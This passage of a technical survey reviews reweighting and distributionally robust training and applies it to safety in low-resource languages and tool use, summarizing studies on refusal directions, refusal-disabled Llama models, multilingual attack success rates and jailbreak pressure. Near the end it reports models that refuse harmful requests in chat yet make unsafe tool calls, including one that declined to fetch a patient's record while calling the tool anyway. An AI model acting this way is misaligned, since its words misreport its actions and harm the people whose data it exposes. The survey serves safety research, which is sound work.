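where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is now the step size for the parameters. As in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis of fine-tuning, every change is a combination of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, whatever the weights. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point that training can reach in this way fits all the answers. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore end there, and so must ERM from the same starting point. The weights affect only the path and the speed.

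A small example shows what this means for a rare group. The training set has 100 photos of cats and dogs, 90 with the animal's usual background (indoors for cats, outdoors for dogs) and 10 with the unusual one. A linear model must score cats $+1$ and dogs $-1$. It has one feature for the animal's shape ($+1$ for cats, $-1$ for dogs) and one for the background ($+1$ indoors, $-1$ outdoors). Each training photo also has its own feature for its accidental details, which is 10 for that photo and 0 for all others.

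If training starts with all parameters at zero, every weighting that reaches zero error produces a parameter of about 0.40 for shape and 0.24 for background. A new cat indoors then scores 0.64, but a new cat outdoors scores only 0.17. Outdoor cats in the training set score 1 because the accidental details of their photos add the other 0.83. Changing the weights doesn't change these numbers, but adding ten more photos with unusual backgrounds would raise the 0.17 to 0.29.

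Zhai and colleagues checked the theorem on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters. A weak penalty on parameter size did not change this. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods reached different parameters.

They extend the result to very wide neural networks, which change so little during training that a linear model approximates them throughout. For any test input in a bounded region, the final outputs of the reweighted and ERM networks differ by at most an amount proportional to $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound. If a penalty keeps the training loss above zero but below $\epsilon$, the outputs differ by at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The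 weights can therefore matter only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data, which is what Sagawa and colleagues observed.

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues show that a linear classifier's decision boundary still converges to the one farthest from the nearest training examples, however the training examples are weighted.

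These proofs assume that the weights settle at positive values, that training runs for a very long time, and that the model is linear or extremely wide. Real networks change their internal features during training, which the wide-network approximation leaves out. The Waterbirds results suggest that this matters, since group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group and ERM scored 60.0%, although both fitted all the training images.

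### How far this applies to language models

The theorem does not apply to pretraining, where a language model cannot reach zero loss because the same words can continue in many ways. Sagawa and colleagues note that trade-offs between groups arise naturally in such generative models. Extra weight on Hausa text would therefore keep having an effect, though it would probably make the model somewhat worse on other text.

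Later rounds of training come closer to its conditions. A model with billions of parameters may be able to memorize every safety prompt and answer in a fine-tuning mix like Olmo 3's if it sees them often enough. In preference training, the loss can approach zero on every pair of answers, much as a classifier's loss does. Developers typically stop after a few passes through the data, which works like early stopping, so the weights keep some influence. But if a handful of Hausa refusals have very large weights, the model will memorize them soonest, and after that their weights will have little effect.

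In the theorem, the end point of training depends only on the training examples and the starting point, so Zhai and colleagues suggest adding examples or starting from a better pretrained model. They also point to loss functions that require a larger safety margin for small groups, or that fall toward zero more slowly, so that the weights still have an effect.

### Why the choice of groups matters

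DRO without groups has a different weakness. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) consider the worst-case error over all distributions within a set f-divergence limit of the training data. They prove that if the loss simply counts mistakes, this error ranks models in the same order as the ordinary error does, up to the point where the worst case reaches 100%. The worst distribution moves as much weight onto the misclassified examples as the limit allows, so the worst-case error depends on how many mistakes there are and not on whether they fall in one group.

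In the cat and dog example, the background model errs on 10% of the photos and the other model on 20%. With a chi-squared radius of 1, a model with error $p$ has a worst-case error of $p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 40% for the background model and 60% for the other. DRO over the chi-squared set therefore selects the background model, as ERM does, while group DRO selects the other model.

In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of the count of mistakes. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that any point where training with f-divergence DRO comes to rest is also one where ERM with a steeper loss comes to rest. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to large errors, including those caused by wrong labels, but does not by itself make the classifier more accurate after a shift. They propose building assumptions about the structure of the shift into the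 uncertainty set, as group DRO does with its groups.

### Rare groups and missing groups in benchmarks

*Change is Hard* compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models. In its main results, the groups are unlabeled, so group DRO can only balance the classes, such as "blond" and "not blond". The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for eight of the datasets. The last column shows results for DFR, which trains the model normally and then retrains only its final layer on balanced data.

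| Dataset | Difficulty | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | misleading background, rare groups | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | misleading attribute, rare class | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | rare class and attributes | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | rare attribute | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | rare attributes | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
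| ImageNetBG | attributes missing from training | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| NICO++ | some attributes missing, others rare | 35.0 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Living17 | attributes missing from training | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 |

The gains are large when a shortcut misleads the model or a class is rare. On the three datasets with missing attributes, however, standard training (ERM) averages 46.5% and the other two methods each average 46.2%. Labeling the groups would not help on these datasets, because a missing group has no training examples to label.

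A further experiment balanced the data only for the network's final layer, which uses the features computed by earlier layers. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with misleading shortcuts and by 11.9 points on those with rare classes. It made no difference for rare attributes and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for missing ones. In the first two cases, ordinary training had apparently already produced useful features, and balancing changed how much the model relied on them. For rare attributes, balancing the data used to train the features themselves raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

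DRO over individual examples did worse than ERM. A CVaR version averaged 57.8% across the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 64.5% for group DRO. These results fit Hu and colleagues' argument about sets without structure. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections also consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

Higher worst-group accuracy often came with lower precision for the worst class, so more of the model's positive predictions were false alarms. An assistant with the same problem would refuse more harmless requests. Worst-group accuracy also depended on how the final model was chosen from those trained. On six of the datasets, choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best available, compared with 1.8 points below when choosing by worst-class accuracy.

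A comparison in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) shows that group DRO can still bring large gains with current pretrained models. The paper uses TabPFN-3, a pretrained model that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labeled rows in its input. Kim, Jo and Chae sort the training rows of each class into clusters, treat the clusters as groups, and use group DRO to train 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that control how strongly each labeled row influences a prediction.

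Across five datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reached 48.0%. Most of the difference comes from the training objective. Training the same few parameters with ERM gave 47.3%, and training the whole model with group DRO gave 69.0%. Each cluster contains only one class, so some of the improvement may come from correcting for rare classes, where *Change is Hard* also found large gains.

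Kim and colleagues also trained models on income data from one US state and tested them on data from the same state or another. Average worst-group accuracy rose by about four points in both settings, but for models trained on Massachusetts data it fell from 77.0% to 70.9% within the state and from 71.9% to 66.4% on data from Michigan. TabPFN's worst-group accuracy had been highest in these two cases, so reweighting had less room to improve it and imperfect groups could lower it more.

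### Robust versions of preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train language models on preferences. For a prompt $s$ with a preferred answer $a_w$ and a rejected answer $a_l$, it minimizes

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w|s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l|s)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

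*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two robust versions of DPO. The first, KLDPO, uses a KL uncertainty set. In the worst case, each pair's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where the constant $\tau$ controls how extreme the weights are. At $\tau=1$, two pairs with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 get weights of 0.31 and 0.69, as in the group DRO example, but here the weights apply to individual pairs rather than groups. Because the DPO loss depends on a single number for each pair, Hu and colleagues' result about steeper losses appears to apply, and pairs with wrong labels may get large weights. The second version, WDPO, uses a Wasserstein set and approximates it with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the data change slightly, so it is not a form of reweighting.

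Their experiments test three different shifts:

- **A new mix of known preferences.** They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on preferences based 90% on a score for fear and 10% on one for anger, then gradually moved the test mix toward anger. DPO did best near the training mix but got much worse as the mix changed, while both robust versions stayed stable. The preference labels were partly random, so every label that the new mix favors already had a positive probability in training.
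- **Partly new preferences.** They trained a model with one billion parameters on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five measures, three of them unused in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five. The unused measures included qualities such as honesty, which probably overlap with the trained ones.
- **New tasks.** On a public leaderboard, KLDPO with $\tau=0.01$ raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions from 0.62 with DPO to 0.75, and its mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22. Its score for multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

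The uncertainty set provides no guarantee for the leaderboard tasks. Some of the gain on those tasks may come from avoiding damage that DPO does to existing skills, since the small model's scores on several tasks fell with longer DPO training.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, try to keep bad examples from dominating. Their method, DoRA, is for training data that mix answers people prefer with answers written by other models. It first trains classifiers to estimate how closely each example matches the preferred answers, and turns the result into a factor $\tilde h$. The training objective is then

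$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tilde h\,\ell/\lambda}\big]$$

so an example's influence on each update is proportional to $\tilde h\,e^{\tilde h\ell/\lambda}$. Consider a dubious example with a loss of 3 and a good one with a loss of 1, at $\lambda=1$. Plain KL-based DRO gives the dubious example 88% of the weight. If its factor is 0.2 and the good example's is 1, DoRA gives it 12%.

The target distribution in DoRA is by definition one component of the training mixture, so the shift only changes the proportions of the components. In the main tests, GPT-4o compared the models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. With LIRE, a method that learns from several answers to each prompt, Mistral-7B won 72.8% of comparisons on a dialogue dataset. Plain DRO lowered this to 65.0%, the classifier's factors alone raised it to 80.8%, and DoRA raised it to 84.0%. On a summarization dataset,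 LIRE alone did best with 82.5%, ahead of DoRA with 81.0% and plain DRO with 70.0%. At least for LIRE, identifying which examples resemble the target helped more than guarding against the worst case.

### The cost of a larger uncertainty set

In *DRO-REBEL*, Sahu and Wells (2025) combine DRO with REBEL, a method that trains a model to match the difference in reward between two answers. They report better worst-case results than earlier DRO methods. Two of their tests repeat Xu and colleagues' emotion and multiple-quality experiments, so one shift is again a re-mixing and the other a set of partly new preferences. Another test uses a dialogue dataset from outside the training domain, which is more clearly a new situation but still ordinary conversation without tools.

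They also analyze how the size of the uncertainty set affects learning from $n$ examples. Under simplifying assumptions, including linear rewards, the error in the learned parameters is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\Delta_n}$$

where $\Delta_n$ bounds the difference between the robust loss and the ordinary one. For KL and chi-squared sets, $\Delta_n$ grows with the square root of the radius. If the set around the observed data is to keep containing the distribution they came from, its radius can shrink no faster than about $1/n$. Then $\Delta_n$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and the error like $n^{-1/4}$. A radius of $1/n^2$ restores the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, but the set soon becomes too small to contain the true distribution, and training behaves like ERM. With 16 times as much data, the error bound falls to a quarter at the faster rate and only to a half at the slower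 one.

Sahu and Wells confirm this trade-off in a simulation. It is less certain whether a cleverer method could avoid it, because in their introduction they present the slower rate as a proven limit for sets that contain the truth, but in their detailed discussion they call it a hypothesis.

Even a set that contains the true training distribution may be far too small for a real shift. In the simulation, the uncertainty set covers changes in the shares of $K$ groups, and its radius comes from the chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. For five groups, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.0095, which lets a group with 1% of the data rise to about 2%. Letting it rise to half of the data takes a radius of 24, however many examples there are. For a fixed radius, Sahu and Wells prove only the slower rate.

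## Languages with little or no safety training data

Languages are convenient groups for reweighting because developers usually know which language each training example is in. If every language has some data, reweighting can considerably improve the languages where the model performs worst, although plain group DRO often fails to do so. If a language has no safety examples, the model's safety in that language depends on what it carries over from other languages.

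### Why the highest loss can belong to the wrong language

*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that turn speech in several languages into text. The usual loss for these models, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the correct text with the recording, then takes the negative logarithm of the sum. Longer recordings tend to have a higher loss even when the model makes few mistakes. In the paper's data, Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight although it was among the best-recognized languages. Some languages also have a higher loss that training cannot remove. Under group DRO, a language whose loss stays highest ends up with nearly all the weight.

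CTC-DRO makes two changes. It computes each language's loss on batches with about the same total length of audio, roughly 50 seconds. It also divides the loss by the language's current weight $q_g$ plus a constant $\alpha$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,\exp\!\big(\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h\,\exp\!\big(\eta L_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)}$$

A high loss therefore raises a language's weight less if that weight is already large. If the losses stayed fixed, the best weights would make $q_g+\alpha$ proportional to $L_g$. For three languages with losses of 1, 1 and 2 and $\alpha=0.1$, the best weights are 0.225, 0.225 and 0.55, whereas group DRO would move the weights toward 0, 0 and 1.

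Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models on five sets of six languages, with an hour of recordings per language, and repeated two of the sets with more data, giving 14 comparisons with ordinary training. They counted wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the correct text. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error in all 14 comparisons. The largest relative reduction was 47.1%, for Cantonese, where the error fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. Plain group DRO raised the worst language's error in 7 of the 14 and the average error in every one. The changed weight update mattered most. Without it, the average error of one model on one set rose from 24.3% to 97.9%.

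Zhou, Levy and colleagues ran into a related problem in earlier work on translation, *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021). Group DRO counts only the highest loss, so it prefers a model with a loss of 1.0 on each of three languages to one with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1. A chi-squared set of radius 0.2 around equal shares (0.1 in their convention, which halves the divergence) favors the model with uneven losses, because its worst-case loss is 0.64, compared with 1.0 for the other. They also subtract the loss that an ordinary model reaches on each language, so a language gains weight when the model being trained does worse on it than the ordinary model.

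On translation from German, French, Tamil and Turkish into English, their method averaged 25.06 BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. Group DRO averaged 23.38, and the best fixed sampling scheme, which draws more sentences from the smaller languages, averaged 24.76. On translation from English into those languages, the scores were 20.72, 19.01 and 20.29 respectively. The gains are small. The weights learned on a set of translated talks suggest that the amount of data was a poor guide to which language needed help. Korean kept a raised weight throughout training although it had the most data, while Hindi, with a tenth as much, lost weight after the early rounds.

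If an assistant's training data includes a few refusals in Hausa, differences in length or wording may still give refusals a higher loss in one language than in another. The language with the highest loss may therefore not be the one where the assistant is least safe.

Every language in these speech and translation tests was in the training data. Safety training often leaves languages out altogether.

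### Refusals learned from English alone

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested how far English refusals carry over to other European languages. The experiments started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop refusing. Those developers had removed the refusal direction from the model's computations, which disables most refusals. The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

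They then retrained the models with DPO on a new dataset, RefusEU. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. For each of 12 languages, the dataset has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

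| Training languages | Examples | 8B model, larger | 8B model, smaller | 70B model, larger | 70B model, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| all except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| all twelve | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

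Training on English alone left clear gaps in the 70-billion-parameter model. In Slovenian, 19.80% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.47% after training on all twelve languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough, and they describe training on all twelve languages as best for both models. But in their results for the smaller languages, the 8-billion-parameter model did better with English alone.

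The twelve-language training also used twelve times as many examples, so some of the large model's improvement may come from the number of examples rather than the added languages. The small model's low rate after English training is less reassuring than it looks, because its replies to questions in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian were often in another language. The share of replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for those four languages.

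Another set of runs trained the small model on one language at a time, which avoids the difference in quantity. After training on English, attack success in Latvian was 6.16%, slightly below the 8.07% after training on Latvian itself. After training on Latvian, attack success in English was still 35%. Transfer also worked well between closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

Training on English refusals removed most of the harmful answers in every language tested, so its effect carries over to other languages. But the original Llama models had safety training before their refusals were disabled, so the new examples may have partly restored behavior the models had already learned.

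### The English refusal signal in four African languages

European languages with millions of web pages are a fairly easy test. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (August 2026) tested models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful questions and write versions adapted to local culture. They then measured the models' internal activations instead of relying only on the answers.

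For English, they subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones to get a direction $r_{\text{en}}$. They did the same within each African language to get $r_\ell$, and computed how much of the English signal remained:

$$\text{retained signal}=100\times\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

A value of 100 means that harmful content shifts the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way. These are the percentages for the literal translations at the models' 16th layer:

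| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the twelve pairs retained less than 10%. Cultural adaptation made little difference to this measure. Literal translations already lost most of the signal, and the shifts for literal and adapted prompts were almost parallel.

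A weak signal can mean that the model does not understand the request, or that it understands but does not treat it as something to refuse. Oppong and colleagues found signs of both. Mistral complied with a harmful request, answering in coherent, grammatical Swahili. On Amharic prompts, the models often produced corrupted script, and the way their tokenizers split Amharic words probably distorts the activations too.

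They also estimated the probability that a model would begin its answer with one of several standard refusal phrases, in English or the local language. The average was about 1%. A model can refuse in other words, so this doesn't show that models failed to refuse in almost 99% of cases, as they concluded. Lemofouet and colleagues, for example, counted far more refusals from Qwen2.5-7B in Hausa.

The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and models of this size generally have no safety training in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored nearly the same in English and ten African languages, which suggests that the gap can be much smaller in a current commercial model.

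### A shared mechanism that some languages barely activate

Other experiments give more direct evidence about what languages share by changing a model's activations and observing the effect. The central result, as Ivanova (2026) recounts in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, comes from Wang and colleagues. They reported in 2025 that removing the English refusal direction almost completely disabled refusals in other languages, and that directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had a similar effect. However, only one of their 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, meaning that it has little digital text and few language tools.

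In October 2026, Ivanova repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The unaltered model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance to at least 97% in all four, although it could not have risen much in Bashkir or Tajik.

Adding the direction is a better test for those two languages. It lowered compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse many Bashkir requests if something activates the refusal mechanism, but the requests themselves rarely activate it.

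The reverse transfer failed for Bashkir. When Ivanova computed the direction from Bashkir prompts and removed it, English compliance stayed at about 6%, whereas removing a direction computed from Belarusian prompts raised it to 93%. One reason is that the model represents harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts similarly. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means heavy overlap, English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. Pushing every Bashkir request toward refusal would therefore probably block many harmless ones.

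Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one several layers after the layer used in the experiments, and the Tajik direction several layers before it. Measurements at a single layer, such as the percentages from Oppong and colleagues, can miss part of a signal. Ivanova's translations were made by machine and checked using knowledge of related languages, so some requests may have lost their harmful meaning.

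Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the shared mechanism in individual neurons. They selected neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers, then linked neurons in neighboring layers that activate together or affect each other into "safety pathways". Other languages share some of these pathways with English. When the researchers replaced the activations in the shared pathways with their averages on harmless prompts, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate in languages other than English rose from 32.54% to 91.67%. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways left the rate at 32.33%.

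They then trained only the parameters belonging to the English pathways, less than 1% of the model, on harmful requests and refusals in several languages. To test transfer, they left one language out of the training data at a time. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, Gemma-2-9B's average attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. The rate fell from 10.16% to 1.90% in Korean, but only from 13.02% to 7.30% in Bengali.

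### Teaching a model with its own English answers

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to transfer safety from English to other languages without collecting any refusals. The method uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward those of the teacher, which stays fixed.

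The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests added six other languages. In Llama-3-8B, self-distillation reduced attack success on the Swahili part of MultiJail from 69.52% to 6.03% with answers written by the teacher, and to 4.13% with the student's own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left it at 50.79%, and DPO at 53.33%. None of the four methods used any Swahili training data.

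The method also contains a form of reweighting, applied to tokens rather than languages. Each token's weight is proportional to

$$w_t=(1-H_t)(1-p_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_t$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first choice. If the teacher is fairly certain ($H_t=0.1$) and the student disagrees ($p_t=0.2$), the weight is 0.72. If the student already agrees ($p_t=0.9$), it is 0.09.

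Qin and colleagues ran the training with and without these weights. Across all ten languages, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 21.21% of the time before this training. Training on the student's own answers with equal weights lowered the rate to 3.33%, and using these weights instead lowered it to 2.03%. By this rough comparison, nearly all of the improvement came from the teacher's guidance.

That guidance depended on connecting the two languages. Giving the teacher the English request without an instruction to reason in English left attack success at 6.98%. Giving it a ready-made refusal instead left attack success at 11.55% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 48.17% to 18.58%. The full method left that score almost unchanged, at 48.16%. The approach needs accurate translations of the training requests and a model that already refuses reliably in English.

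### Why the findings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from testing models at different stages of training. Oppong et al. and Ivanova tested models as released, while Qin et al. and Miao et al. tested them after further safety training in several languages. A model whose refusals in a language are only weakly linked to its refusals in English can still improve a lot in that language after such training. Llama-3-8B, for example, did worse in Swahili than in any of the other nine languages before self-distillation, but improved greatly afterwards.

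The amount of text in a language also matters, but it doesn't determine the outcome alone. Belarusian behaved much like English in Ivanova's tests and Bashkir did not, which fits the difference in how much text each language has. But Swahili retained 27.3% of the English signal in Llama and had a negative value in both Mistral and Qwen2.5. What a particular model has learned about a language seems to matter more than a general label such as "low-resource".

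The choice of measure can change the conclusion. After self-distillation with the teacher's answers, Qwen-3-8B still had an attack success rate of 63.81% in Swahili. Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successful attacks, and these made up 57.14 percentage points of that rate. Only 6.67% of the answers were unsafe. The model had largely stopped giving harmful help, so the training succeeded if only harmful answers count as failures, but not if the model must give an understandable refusal.

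### Adding examples in dozens of languages

Developers can also supply the missing examples directly. However, a well-trained language model often refuses to translate harmful requests, which makes it hard to translate them in bulk. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoids these refusals by using templates. A language model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labeled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. It then translates the harmless template and fills the blanks in the new language. Other models check that the result is fluent and still harmful.

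The blanks can take ordinary harmful terms, harmless terms, or names from a list of local groups, institutions and events. The harmless versions help detect over-refusal, where a model refuses requests that are safe to answer. The resulting corpus, MSafeTemp, has about 1.8 million training prompts in 44 languages, made from 2,500 English requests. A separate test set has 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, made from 200 requests.

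On this test set, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no harmful answers to the original English requests but had an attack success rate of 13.7% on the translated prompts. Llama-3.3-70B had a higher rate in English (13.0%) than on the translated prompts (5.3%), so English is not always the safest language. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was at or below 0.5% on both.

Local names did not make attacks more successful overall, and they lowered the success rate for five of the seven models in the paired comparison. But they exposed some weaknesses that generic terms did not. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the rest of the wording the same, local and generic terms succeeded about equally often, yet fewer than half of the successful requests were the same. Among the failures that occurred with only one kind of term, about 45% appeared only with local names. A translated test set would have missed these failures,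 as would training on translations alone.

They also fine-tuned four small models on the corpus and then applied DPO. The table shows the results in percent before and after both steps, with attack success and over-refusal measured on the 60-language test set.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
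| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Attack success fell for every model, and it fell almost as much in languages missing from the training set as in those included. All four models became worse at mathematics, perhaps because of the general instruction data in the mix. Olmo also began to refuse many more harmless requests, though the true increase may be smaller because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

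### Which part of the problem reweighting can solve

Reweighting becomes relevant for the assistant once its training data include harmful requests in Hausa with good refusals. If the assistant still fails on similar requests because English dominates the training, giving the Hausa examples more weight may help. The speech results suggest that the developers should then adjust for differences between languages in the loss itself.

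If the assistant understands Hausa and refuses to help with a fraud in English, but helps with the same fraud in Hausa, missing data is the more likely cause. New Hausa examples can correct that, and the results for Swahili and Korean show that examples in other languages are sometimes enough. Requests that name local organizations or events may need their own examples.

If the model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Hausa, or cannot write a coherent reply, the problem is in its representation of the language. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Qwen-3's invalid Swahili answers fit this description. Such a model probably needs more ordinary text in the language before refusal training can work properly. Without that text, adding refusal examples or giving them more weight could teach the model to refuse most Hausa requests, which would lower its attack success rate but make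 it nearly useless to Hausa speakers.

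## Tools, agentic tasks and higher stakes

To test whether safety training carries over to tool use, researchers have to check what a model does as well as what it writes. A model with a browser and an email account can refuse in writing to send a fraudulent email and then send it anyway. Switching the language of a request from English to Hausa doesn't create this problem, because the assistant can still only help or decline.

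### Requests that models refuse in chat but carry out with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. In one version of a request, the model can only chat. In another, it also has five tools for its setting (finance, healthcare, education or law), such as one for retrieving a patient's record or one for changing a grade. A third version adds pressure typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Half the prompts are harmful and half are benign. The phrasing and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) also vary.

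A program checks each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health information or leaving out a required approval. The main measure counts only the harmful requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\text{divergence}=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat but leading to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Refusing few requests in chat therefore doesn't by itself raise or lower a model's score. The table gives percentages for 384 harmful groups per model. The last column, derived from the published rates, shows how often models made unsafe calls on requests they had not refused in chat.

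| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | Divergence under pressure | Unsafe calls if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 65.7 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 14 |

All five models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat, so some of the refusal behavior seems to carry over to tool use. The difference is large for Llama (23% against 48%) and small for Qwen3 (52% against 62%). Part of the difference may come from the system prompts, a third of which contain safety reminders that could make a model both refuse more in chat and act more safely with tools.

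Qwen3 and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen3's divergence was more than twice Llama's. They resemble the two assistants in the earlier argument about support, which behave identically on the training data but differently outside it. A developer who measured only chat refusals could not have known which model would be safer with tools.

Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but this is less reassuring than it looks because every one of those calls was unsafe. The model also used tools on just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

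Safety reminders in the system prompt made every model less likely to make unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat. This divergence fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but was still 39% in Qwen3, down from 63%.

In one healthcare example, a user asked Gemma to quietly retrieve a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do this and explained why, but in the same turn it called the record tool with the option for protected health information switched on.

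The tool versions of the prompts name specific tools and the chat versions don't, so the comparison changes the wording as well as the model's abilities. Gupta and colleagues also collected the model's tool calls but didn't execute them, so the results don't show how a model behaves over a longer task.

Reweighting could reduce the divergence only if a model's safety data include some harmful requests with tools, paired with safe behavior.

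### What the refusal direction explains

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They computed a refusal direction for each one, as in the experiments on languages, and measured how strongly each prompt activated it just before the model began its reply. In four of the five models, harmful requests activated the direction less when tools were available, while the fifth, Llama, showed no clear change.

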